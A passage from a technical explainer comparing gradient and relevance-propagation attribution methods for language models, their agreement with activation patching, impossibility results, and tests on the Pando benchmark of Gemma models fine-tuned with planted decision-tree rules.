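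The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. When You et al. removed many tokens in order of their scores, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant tokens slightly better than CP-LRP on the single sentences (0.83 against 0.79), though not on the full reviews.

### How closely RelP matches activation patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on prompts such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", which the model should continue with "Anna". They paired each prompt with one that swapped the two people's roles. Using 100 such pairs, they correlated the estimated and measured effects of each patch on the difference between the two names' logits. A correlation of 1 means perfect linear agreement. The residual stream is the running representation to which each layer adds its results. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching first and RelP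 second, rounded to two decimals.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
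| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gains were large for the residual stream and most MLPs, but usually small for attention outputs, where ordinary gradients were often already accurate. According to Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, attribution patching did poorly on the residual stream because of large activations and normalization. The LN rule changes the normalization operation.

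The Gemma2-2B row is the most relevant to Pando, which used an instruction-tuned version of that model. RelP nearly doubled the residual-stream correlation for Gemma2-2B, to 0.77. But RelP's correlation fell with model size in each of the three families with more than one model, and it was only 0.55 for Qwen2-7B, so results from a two-billion-parameter model may not carry over to a much larger one.

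A second experiment compared methods for finding the parts of Pythia-70M that make verbs agree with their subjects. RelP found sets of parts that preserved this behavior about as well as those from integrated gradients with ten points per path, and it used a fraction of the computation.

### AttnLRP, RelP and integrated gradients on a wider benchmark

A broader comparison is less favorable to RelP. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 12 combinations of model and task, using four models of up to eight billion parameters. The tasks included the name-completion task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each method ranked the model's attention heads and MLPs. The researchers kept the top-ranked parts, replaced the activations of the rest with those from a contrasting prompt, and measured how much of the original logit difference remained.

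They repeated this while keeping anywhere from 0.1% of the parts to all of them, and took the area under the curve. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Scores above 1 are possible because part of a network can favor the original answer more strongly than the whole does. A second measure, compactness, is based on how often the kept parts still produce the original answer, with more weight given to small sets of parts.

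| Method | Logit difference kept (area) | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP with frozen attention weights | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP with ordinary attention gradients | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |

AttnLRP matched integrated gradients on the first measure with a tenth of the backward passes, but it was slightly worse at finding small sets. Integrated gradients improved greatly when the number of points rose from five to ten, but 30 points brought no further gain. GIM, a related method from 2026, computes the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, which evens out the attention weights. In the earlier example with a weight of 0.99, this raises the derivative from about 0.01 to 0.04.

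The results also explain an apparent conflict over GPT-2 small. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP closely matched activation patching on the name-completion task, but Arora and colleagues measured a RelP score of 0.25 for the same model and task, no better than chance. The main version of RelP that Arora and colleagues tested includes the AH rule, which the original experiments left out. Without that rule, the score rose to 1.41. On Llama 3.1, however, dropping the rule lowered the score for this task from 1.11 to 0.41.

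These results conflict with the finding by You and colleagues that freezing attention weights helped. One study measured the effect of masking words in BERT, and the other measured the importance of internal parts in models that generate text. Scoring the fields of a car listing involves input text, as in the first study, but a model that generates text, as in the second, so neither study settles which attention rule an auditor should use.

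The differences between methods also depend on how finely one divides the network. When Arora and colleagues scored individual MLP neurons at each token in Llama 3.1, gradient × input came within 0.2 of integrated gradients on the first measure in all eight tasks, but was less compact in every one. Their own method, which learns a ranking by training on many pairs of prompts, averaged 2.06 on the main benchmark. It ranks parts for a whole task but does not explain the decision on a single row.

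### A conserved total does not make a score causal

Like completeness in integrated gradients, conservation does not determine how to divide the total. You et al. illustrate this with the product of 2, 3 and 4. If the code computes (2 × 3) × 4 and splits relevance equally at each multiplication, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they are 12, 6 and 6. Both sets add up to 24, but setting any one of the three numbers to zero would make the product zero.

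The same thing happened in two small attention networks without softmax, which You and colleagues built to compute the same function with the multiplications in a different order. The AttnLRP scores from the two networks had a correlation of 0.79 with each other and almost none with the effect of removing a pixel. Integrated gradients gave both networks identical scores, as its axioms require, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing a pixel. Consistency between equivalent networks therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

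Stricter conservation did not help in the Matryoshka comparison either. Arora and colleagues tried a variant of AttnLRP with a softmax rule designed to conserve relevance, and its average score was 0.56, compared with 1.32 for AttnLRP itself. Letting ordinary gradients through the attention weights in RelP raised its average from 0.72 to 0.85, even though this breaks conservation.

The Half rule can rank fields in the wrong order. Suppose Δ = a·b + c, where a = 3 comes from condition, b = 4 from mpg and c = 8 from price. Setting either a or b to zero lowers Δ by 12, and setting c to zero lowers it by 8. Gradient × input gives the same values, 12, 12 and 8, but they add up to 32 while Δ is 20. The Half rule gives 6, 6 and 8, which add up to 20 but rank price first.

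The Half rule is more accurate when both factors come from the same field. If a signal of 3 from mpg is multiplied by itself, removing the signal lowers the output from 9 to 0. Gradient × input attributes 18 to mpg, while the Half rule attributes 9. A gated layer in a real model can mix both cases, because its two signals may each depend on several fields.

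## When does a gradient match the effect of changing the field?

The resampling test swaps one value of a field for another, such as 35 mpg for 20. A gradient describes how Δ responds to a tiny change in the embedding. To predict the result of the swap from the gradient, we have to assume that Δ keeps changing at the same rate along the straight line from one embedding to the other.

### The first-order estimate

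Suppose the mpg figure is a single token a, and we replace it with token b while the rest of the prompt stays the same. If g is the gradient of Δ at the embedding of a, then

Δ(b) − Δ(a) ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g.

This first-order estimate is exact if Δ is linear along the line between the two embeddings. If Δ curves, the error grows roughly with the square of the distance when the distance is small. For a continuous input, we could shrink the step until the error was negligible, but the vocabulary fixes the distance between the embeddings of "35" and "20".

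After one backward pass, each candidate value requires only a dot product. An auditor could estimate Δ for all 50 other mpg values in the Pando range and predict a flip wherever the estimate changes sign. For a field of several tokens, the estimate is the sum of the dot products for each token, provided the old and new values split into the same number of tokens. If the estimates were accurate, this would be a resampling test that needs very little compute.

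A gradient norm can't be used this way because it discards direction. Suppose a token has gradient (3, 4), whose norm is 5. A replacement that shifts the embedding by (0.6, 0.8) changes Δ by an estimated 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, while one that shifts it by (0.8, −0.6) changes Δ by an estimated 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Both shifts have length 1, and the gradient norm is 5 in both cases. In 2,500 dimensions, a step in a random direction typically has about a fiftieth of the effect of an equally long step along the gradient. Differences between the embeddings of number tokens are not random directions, but they don't necessarily line up with the gradient either.

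### A rule with a threshold

The simplest way for the estimate to fail is a threshold. Imagine a model that prefers cars below 32 mpg, and pretend for now that it receives mpg as an ordinary number m:

Δ(m) = 8σ((32 − m)/2) − 4,

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Δ is close to 4 for thirsty cars, passes through 0 at 32 mpg and is close to −4 for economical ones. The slope has size 1 at the threshold and about 0.0005 at 50 mpg.

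| Change in mpg | First-order estimate of the change in Δ | Actual change in Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 32 to 31 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| 32 to 20 | 12 | 4.0 |
| 35 to 20 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| 50 to 20 | 0.015 | 8.0 |

The gradient estimate is good for one step from the threshold, three times too large for a long step from the threshold, and more than 500 times too small when starting from 50 mpg. So a small gradient can mean either that the model ignores mpg or that this car's mpg is far from the threshold.

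The resampling test does not have this problem. The model rejects both a car with 35 mpg and a car with 50 mpg. For each car, 22 of the 51 possible mpg values would change the answer to "yes", so redrawing mpg flips the answer 43% of the time. Yet the gradient is about 1,200 times larger for the 35 mpg car than for the 50 mpg car.

Averaging the size of the slope over many cars helps. If mpg is spread evenly from 10 to 60, the average is about 0.16, which no longer looks like zero. But the 13 values from 26 to 38 account for over 90% of that average, and a random sample of ten cars has about a 5% chance of including no car in that range.

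### Two fields that are each sufficient

The earlier rule "used or at least 30 mpg" defeats the gradient as well as the single-field test. Let a = 1 if the car is used and b = 1 if it gets at least 30 mpg, and let the model's output be

f = a + b − ab,

which is 1 if either condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a used car with 35 mpg, changing either field alone changes nothing, as we saw with the resampling test. The gradient misses both fields too, since the derivative with respect to a is 1 − b = 0 and the derivative with respect to b is 1 − a = 0.

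Integrated gradients gives each field ½ if the reference input is (0, 0). It gives the same scores for a rule that requires both conditions, f = ab, so the scores don't distinguish the two rules.

| Rule, evaluated at a = b = 1 | Gradient for each field | Effect of setting one field to 0 | Effect of setting both to 0 | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | −1 | ½ each |
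| Both are needed | 1 | −1 | −1 | ½ each |

Integrated gradients shows that both fields are involved, but its scores cannot distinguish a car that would lose its "yes" after one change from a car that would keep it. The scores also depend on the reference input. If the reference is a new car with 35 mpg, (0, 1), both scores under the first rule are zero.

Gradients can also fail to show why an input was rejected when the rule requires both conditions. A new car with 20 mpg fails both, so correcting one field leaves the answer at "no", and both gradients are again zero. The same can happen when a lender turns down an applicant for two separate reasons.

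Changing fields together reveals effects that changing them one at a time misses. For the used car with 35 mpg, redrawing condition and mpg together would flip the answer about 20% of the time. But ten fields make 45 pairs and 120 triples, so testing other rows usually takes less computation. A used car with 20 mpg meets only one of the two conditions, and for that row the gradient for *a* and the effect of changing it both have size 1.

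### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods, those that are both complete and linear, cannot avoid examples like these in general. A method is complete, as defined earlier, if its scores add up to the difference in output from the reference. It is linear if, when the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients is both complete and linear, and so is SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value.

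Suppose mpg is the only field, and Δ is 0 for a reference car that gets 20 mpg and 3 for the actual car, which gets 35. Completeness then requires the score for mpg to be 3. In one model, Δ rises steadily by 0.2 per mile per gallon. In another, it rises to 4 at 30 mpg and then falls, passing through 3 at 35. Raising the actual car's mpg slightly would increase Δ in the first model and decrease it in the second, but the score for mpg is 3 in both.

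The theorem generalizes this. Fix a row, a feature, an interval around the feature's value and a reference, and pick any two ways the model might behave inside the interval, such as rising or falling. An auditor looks at the attribution scores and decides which of the two behaviors the model has. Let the sensitivity and specificity be the auditor's worst-case rates of getting each behavior right, over all the models in the class. Then

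specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

and someone who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would do equally well. The proof constructs a model for any local behavior and any score one cares to name. It leaves the function alone inside the interval and bends it outside until the total comes out right.

The theorem assumes that the reference lies at least partly outside the interval, which is nearly always true in practice. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to contain functions that behave as specified inside the interval and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods work for them. The proof is for continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it carries over to discrete inputs with more than a few values. They also extend it to groups of features, which matters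 here because a field is a group of embedding coordinates.

This worst-case result shows that the scores alone guarantee nothing about local behavior, but it leaves open whether training tends to produce models in which the two disagree. Bilodeau and colleagues address this question in two ways. They first take very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and ask how often the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs. They put the rate between a quarter and a half. For example, if n = 2 and the reference data have mean 0 and mean square 0.75, the score is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

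They also trained small neural networks on real data, including five standard tables on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, within 10% of the feature's range, and, in a separate task, whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs near a row, sometimes did much better on the tables but also failed in many cases. On images, every method was close to guessing.

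The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test based on the gradient can always separate an insensitive model from a sensitive one if the change is small enough. For larger changes, they recommend running the model repeatedly on edited inputs. This method has a guarantee if the output cannot change too fast, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, they estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect, with 90% sensitivity, whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%.

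### Two models with the same answers and different gradients

Another objection is that a classifier's probabilities do not determine the gradients of its logits (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020, *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*). If we add the same function q(x) to every logit, the probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on differences between logits. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of q, and q can be any differentiable function.

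*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, an image classifier. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture instead of the soccer ball, while those computed from the probabilities did not change.

This manipulation does not change the logit difference, because (logit_yes + q) − (logit_no + q) is still Δ. This is another reason to differentiate Δ rather than the "yes" logit alone.

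Srinivas and Fleuret's second construction does affect Δ. It adds a small, rapid ripple, ε sin(kx), to the output. With ε = 0.01 and k = 1,000, the ripple changes the output by at most 0.01 but can change the slope by 10, ten times the steepest slope in the threshold example. They describe this for the training loss, and the same arithmetic holds for any smooth output.

In principle, this problem is even worse for a language model, because the only inputs it ever receives are embeddings of real tokens, which are isolated points. Two models could give identical logits for every possible car listing and still have different gradients at every token, because the gradient also depends on how the function behaves between those points. The resampling test would correctly give the same result for both models.

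Ordinary training isn't expected to produce such extreme ripples, but a model's smoothness still seems to affect its gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret trained image classifiers with extra loss terms that either smoothed or roughened how the logits vary around real images. The standard model was 78% accurate, the roughened model 75% and one of the smoothed models 77%. To test the gradients, they removed the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured how well accuracy held up. The smoothed models' gradients were much better than the roughened model's at identifying dispensable pixels. They were even better than the standard model's own gradients at identifying pixels the standard model could do without. Gradients therefore seem to reflect how smooth a model is and how it represents its data, as well as how it decides.

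Some scores also change when the model's behavior and gradients both stay the same. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two handwritten-digit networks that give the same predictions, although one encodes pixel brightness from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients were identical, but gradient × input differed, as did integrated gradients from an all-zero reference input. Similarly, if the earlier linear model measured fuel economy as miles per gallon above 20, gradient × input for a 35-mpg car would fall from 3.5 to 1.5 without any decision changing.

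### The case for the gradient

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, argue that the gradient is the right score for a smooth classifier with continuous inputs. They ask two things of a score s. Its sign should show whether raising the feature raises or lowers the output, and its size should predict how much:

C(x + h) = C(x) + h · s + error, where error / ‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0.

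Here C is the probability that the classifier assigns to a label. The second requirement is the definition of a derivative, so only the gradient meets it. Any score that always gets the local sign right must have the same sign as the gradient wherever the gradient is nonzero.

These guarantees cover only a neighborhood whose size depends on the row. Potyka and colleagues show with a simple example that no method can do better in general. Suppose the classifier's output is σ(x²), so that values far from zero in either direction count as positive, just as low and high blood pressure can both be warning signs. At x = −0.5 the output is 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers it to 0.50, but raising x to 1 increases it to 0.73, so neither sign is correct for every increase. The gradient's sign is reliable over the whole range only if the output never changes direction along that feature. Even then, the predicted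 size of the change can be badly wrong, as it was at 50 mpg.

Potyka and colleagues trained logistic regressions on tables about diabetes, banknotes and breast tumors, and compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking of the model's weights. The rank correlation was 1.00 on all three tables for gradients, at least 0.98 for LIME and between −0.07 and 0.27 for SHAP. The results for gradients and SHAP were to be expected. In a logistic regression, the gradient is the vector of weights times a common factor. SHAP measures a feature's contribution relative to typical data, so a patient's blood pressure gets a score near zero if it is average, however large its weight. The low correlations are therefore as much a sign that SHAP measures something different as that it performs badly.

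This argument and the impossibility theorem conflict less than their titles suggest. Both support the gradient for very small changes but not for large ones. Potyka and colleagues also limit their claim to continuous data and blame the gradient's poor reputation in language on words being discrete. A car's mpg is discrete too once someone writes it into a prompt.

### Tests with AND and OR rules

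*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) tests how often 14 attribution methods go wrong on small convolutional networks and transformers trained on simple logic. The methods include integrated gradients and several versions of relevance propagation, but not the plain gradient. The datasets follow a design from *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024), in which groups of inputs feed into AND, OR or exclusive-or gates and a final gate combines the results. Other inputs do not affect the correct answer. Because the rules are known and the inputs are independent, one can list which inputs are needed in each case. For example, a positive AND needs all its inputs, while a positive OR needs only one positive input.

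They then counted the cases in which a needed input scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant one, using only networks that classified every held-out case correctly. With the two answers weighted equally, integrated gradients had the lowest rate, 26%, compared with 45% for a version of SHAP and 35% to 53% for the relevance propagation methods. Many methods had more trouble when several inputs were needed together than when one of several was enough. Exclusive-or, where the effect of one input reverses depending on another, was hard for all of them.

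A high score for an irrelevant input is not always strictly an error. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge that a network can be right every time and still let an irrelevant input move its logits a little. A score based on logits would then correctly register an influence that never changes an answer. Missing a needed input can't be explained this way, and an auditor who looked only at the top of the list would regularly miss needed inputs.

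Interactions between features can also cause methods that use no gradients to fail. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested LIME, SHAP and similar methods on thousands of models with known feature contributions. All of the methods eventually failed, especially when features interacted. Interactions are difficult partly because these methods reduce a joint effect to one number per field.

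### Estimated and measured patches

The most direct evidence comes from comparing attribution patching with activation patching. Attribution patching gives a first-order estimate of how the output would change if an internal activation were replaced, while activation patching replaces it and measures the actual change. Patching the embeddings of the mpg tokens is the same as editing the mpg figure in the prompt. Most studies patch attention heads or neurons after the embeddings, so they test the same approximation at a different point in the model.

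*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reported an early comparison of gradient estimates with the measured effects of connections between parts of a model. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were, on average, too large by a factor of about two. For the connection with the largest estimate, the researchers gradually moved the activation from its original value to its replacement. The effect rose steeply and then leveled off, as it does when mpg goes from 32 to 20.

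Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, focused on the opposite error, in which an important part gets an estimate near zero. They found two causes. One is a flat region, usually in attention, as in the earlier example with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. The smaller weight becomes large only if its raw score rises by about log(1/0.01) = 4.6. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes this point in general form. A rise of 4.6 takes the weight from 0.01 to 0.5, but the gradient predicts an increase of only 0.05. To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

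The other cause is cancellation. An activation can affect the output directly and also through later layers that partly offset the direct effect. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 4%, the estimated total is about zero. Kramár and colleagues break up such cancellations by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. They also advise using the estimates only to choose what to measure first, then patching the top candidates. This saves far more work in a large model with billions of candidate neurons than in a car listing with ten fields.

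### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyze the error itself. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation, then

measured effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where the remainder shrinks with the cube of the length of δ. The first term measures how much the output curves in the direction of the change.

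Most of the error arises in the layers that process the changed activation afterward, rather than in the nonlinearity next to the patched part, such as a neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of this nonlinearity, the local curvature, barely predicts the error. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with local curvature made them far worse, with errors above 750%. This is a problem for scores at the embeddings, because the entire network comes after them.

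Computing the term ½δᵀHδ takes one additional backward pass and does not require all of H. Zhang and Wang add the term to the first-order estimate as a correction. They also divide it by the size of the estimate to get a warning signal, since a ratio near 1 means that curvature could cancel or double the estimate.

We can try both on the threshold example. For the change from 50 to 20 mpg, the first-order estimate is 0.015 and the second-order term is 0.111, so the warning signal is 7.5. This is a clear warning, but the corrected estimate of 0.126 is still far below 8. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path into steps and correct each one. Five steps of 6 mpg give 8.3, within 5% of the true change. Most of this improvement comes from using several points, since the first-order estimates at the same five points already add up to 8.2.

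The error was a percentage of the range of true effects, measured on the five attention heads or other components with the largest true effects. The output was the log-probability of the correct next word.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name completion | 18% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, name completion | 22% | 47% | 18% | 17% |
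| Gemma-2-2B, name completion | 17% | 9% | 7% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 52% | 43% | 41% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name completion | 20% | 8% | 4% | too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53% | 51% | 49% | too costly |

The one-step correction usually helped, but for Pythia-410M it overshot and doubled the error. Integrated gradients, applied to one component at a time, was about as accurate as the five-step version with the same number of backward passes. On factual recall, where the researchers replaced a word with a random one, every method's estimates were still far off. Replacing a word at random is a large change to the input, and changing one price to another may be too.

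The estimates were more accurate about the order of effects than about their sizes. For Gemma-2-2B on factual recall, Kendall's rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.72 despite the 52% error, which means that 86% of pairs were in the right order. Individual parts could still be badly misplaced in the ranking. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its measured effect but 27th by its estimate, and the correction brought it up to 12th.

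The errors also follow a pattern. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, and that a component's error tended to have the same sign from prompt to prompt. Averaging over many prompts does not remove this kind of error, but measuring a few prompts exactly and subtracting each component's typical error cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall. If the errors for fields behave similarly, an auditor could measure the effect of editing price in a few dozen rows and use the results to correct the average gradient estimate for the rest, but these experiments only covered internal components.

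### Agreement that depends on the model

Gradient estimates that match measured effects in one model may not match them in another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They edited the instructions, for example by changing "left" to "right", and compared the effects estimated from gradients with the measured effects in the layers that generate the robot's movements. The correlation was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.09 in π0.5.

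In four layers of π0.5, when the edit reversed a direction, the estimate was zero or slightly positive, while the measured effect was strongly negative. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect a threshold or saturation but did not test this. The models differ in how the instruction reaches the part that generates movements, but also in other ways, so the study cannot isolate the cause. Its edits resemble an auditor's edits to a table row, in that a small change of wording reverses the meaning.

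Whether a gradient matches the measured effect also depends on the choice of output. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) used gradients to estimate how much a model's training loss would rise if one component took its average value. In three of five small transformers trained on bracket sequences, the estimates were negatively correlated with the measured effects. In Pythia-70M, the correlation over six layers was 0.05, compared with 0.98 for integrated gradients. McCann attributes the poor estimates to training ending near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is small and mostly noise, so nearly all of the effect comes from curvature. The 0.98 is expected, because integrated gradients that move one component at a time add up to the measured effect by completeness.

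Training does not minimize Δ in the same way, so gradients of Δ should be less affected. Using a loss as the output cannot fully explain the robot results, however, because Wulff and Cangelosi did so for both models and the estimates failed in only one.

### When the two should agree

The first-order estimate closely matches the effect of an edit if Δ is nearly linear along the whole line between the old and new embeddings. If K is the greatest curvature along that line, the error is at most ½K‖δ‖². In the threshold example, K is about 0.19, so the estimate of 1 for the change from 32 to 31 mpg is within 0.1 of the true effect. For the change from 32 to 20, the estimate is 12 but the error could be as large as 14, so the bound doesn't guarantee even that the estimate has the right sign.

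K is unknown for a real language model. Checking the gradient at both ends of the line doesn't make up for this, because the slope is close to zero at both 50 mpg and 20 mpg, and all the change happens in between. Checking the gradient at several points along the line would reveal the change, but so would simply running the model on the edited row.

Weaker conditions are enough to predict the direction of the change or to rule out a change in the answer. If Δ moves in only one direction along the line and the estimate is not zero, the estimate has the right sign, even if its size is wrong. If the magnitude of the current Δ exceeds the magnitude of the estimated change plus its largest possible error, the edit cannot flip the answer. So when the model is nearly undecided, even a small error in the estimate can lead to a wrong prediction about the decision.

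All of this concerns changing one field in one row while the others are held fixed. When either of two fields is enough on its own to produce the decision, the gradient estimate and the actual effect of changing one of them can both be zero.

Ranking fields by gradient norm also requires typical replacements to move the embedding a similar distance, and at a similar angle to the gradient, in every field. Suppose the gradient norm is 2 for both color and price, but swapping one color for another moves the embedding half as far as swapping one price for another, at the same angle. The first-order effect of changing the color is then half that of changing the price.

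## Do gradient scores pick out the fields of a rule planted in the model?

It is hard to verify that Δ is nearly linear between two embeddings in a language model. It is easier to take a model with a known rule and check whether the fields in that rule get high scores. Zhong and colleagues built the Pando models to make this check possible.

### Planting a rule in Gemma

The models are copies of Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a small chat model from Google, each trained to make one of three decisions: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a movie, or whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Each scenario has ten fields, five with two possible values and five with whole numbers. For cars, the two-valued fields are brand, color, drivetrain, interior and condition.

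The rules are decision trees. A tree of depth 1 tests one thing, such as whether the car is used, and outputs yes or no. A tree of depth d, from 1 to 4, uses d of the ten fields, picked at random. Every path through the tree tests all d fields, though the order may differ between branches, so a depth-3 tree has eight endpoints. Tests on numeric fields split the data near the median. The yes and no labels at the endpoints are random, except that each answer has to cover between 40% and 60% of inputs.

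This balance condition excludes depth-2 rules in which either of two fields is enough for approval. For example, "used or at least 35 mpg" would approve about three quarters of cars, so it can't be a depth-2 rule in Pando. As we saw earlier, such rules can give both fields a gradient of zero. The depth-2 models don't test this case, though it can occur inside one branch of a deeper tree.

Each model trained on 100,000 examples, written in about 1,000 different phrasings with about 600 different closing questions, such as "Decision:" or "Sign the papers?". Zhong and colleagues tested the models on 2,000 new rows, all written in a single sentence pattern that was not among the 1,000, and kept only models that got more than 95% right. About one in ten failed, and they replaced each of these with a model trained from a different random seed. They ended up with 20 models for each combination of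 depth, scenario and type of explanation training, or 720 in total. They analyzed the gradient scores in the 80 car models that learned only to answer yes or no, so the explanation training matters less here.

Training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to selected matrices, in this case those that produce the queries and values in attention. The MLP weights did not change, so the planted rule has to work through changes in how attention weights tokens and what information it copies from them.

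Zhong and colleagues ran the resampling test to confirm which fields matter, and it recovered the fields in the planted trees. Their released files store the results by rule, not by model, which suggests that they may have run the test on the tree itself. If so, only the 95% accuracy requirement links the tree to the language model, and a model could meet it even if some other field determined a few percent of its answers.

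### What makes a score high or low

A field's score could be high because the rule uses the field or because fields of that kind always score high. Zhong and colleagues separated these influences with a variance decomposition. They took the five two-valued fields in ten rows from each of the 80 car models, which gives 4,000 scores per method. They then measured how much of the variance in the scores is explained by knowing which field was scored, how much more by also knowing its value, and how much more by also knowing whether the model's rule uses it.

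Two fields illustrate the calculation. The average RelP score for color is 1.8 in models that ignore color and 10.0 in models that use it. For brand, the averages are 3.0 and 10.2. Of the variance in these four numbers, about 1% is explained by which field is scored, and almost all the rest by whether the rule uses that field.

They compared gradient scores with two other ways of reading a model's internals. One, the logit lens, applies the model's final matrix to the representation at an earlier layer, to see which tokens would rank highest if the model stopped there. Its score for a field is the logit of the field's name, such as "color". The average score for color is −4.2 in models that ignore it and −3.7 in models that use it. For brand, the averages are −9.9 and −9.5. The choice of field accounts for about 99% of the variance in these four averages.

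A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features". Another language model has written a short description of each feature, and a field's score depends on the active features whose descriptions mention it. Three versions differ in the features they select: the most active ones, the ones distinctive for this text, or the ones with the largest gradient-based effect on the decision.

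| Score | Which field | Its value (added) | In the rule or not (added) | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 | 0.392 |
| Gradient norm | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 | 0.737 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.507 |
| SAE, most active | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.870 |
| SAE, distinctive | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.651 |
| SAE, gradient-ranked | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.994 |

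Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradient methods track the model's decision, while the other readouts mostly track which fields are present in the text. In the blog post *Pando: A Controlled Benchmark for Interpretability Methods*, one of the researchers calls this the difference between what a model "represents" and what it "does".

The numbers support this well for RelP but only in part for gradient norms, because nearly three quarters of the variance in gradient norms is unrelated to the field, its value or the rule. That variance must come from differences between rows and between models. An auditor who looked at the gradient norm of one field in one row would often be seeing this unrelated variation.

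Leaving out the numeric fields also makes the gradient methods look less biased toward particular fields than they are. Zhong and colleagues publish average scores for all ten fields, so we can estimate the result for the full set. The average tree uses 2.5 of the ten fields, so we assume that each field is in the rule of a quarter of the models. For RelP on the two-valued fields, the averages then imply that which field a score belongs to explains 0.06 times as much variance as whether the rule uses that field. For gradient norms, the ratio is 0.3. Both ratios agree with the published results. With all ten fields, they rise to about 0.3 for RelP and 0.7 for gradient norms.

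The case against the other readouts is weaker than the table suggests, since it depends on how one turns them into a score per field. The features in the gradient-ranked SAE version mention a given car field only 0.2 to 0.3 times per row on average, so there is little to score. According to the same post, the team did not adapt the SAEs or the logit lens to the fine-tuned models, partly because of the cost. These results show that the readouts failed as supplied, but not that the activations lack the information.

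### The same field in different models

A second analysis covers all ten fields and uses the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, to measure how well a field's score reveals whether the rule uses it. For color, the AUC is the probability that color scores higher on a random row from a model that uses color than on a random row from a model that doesn't. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score is no better than chance.

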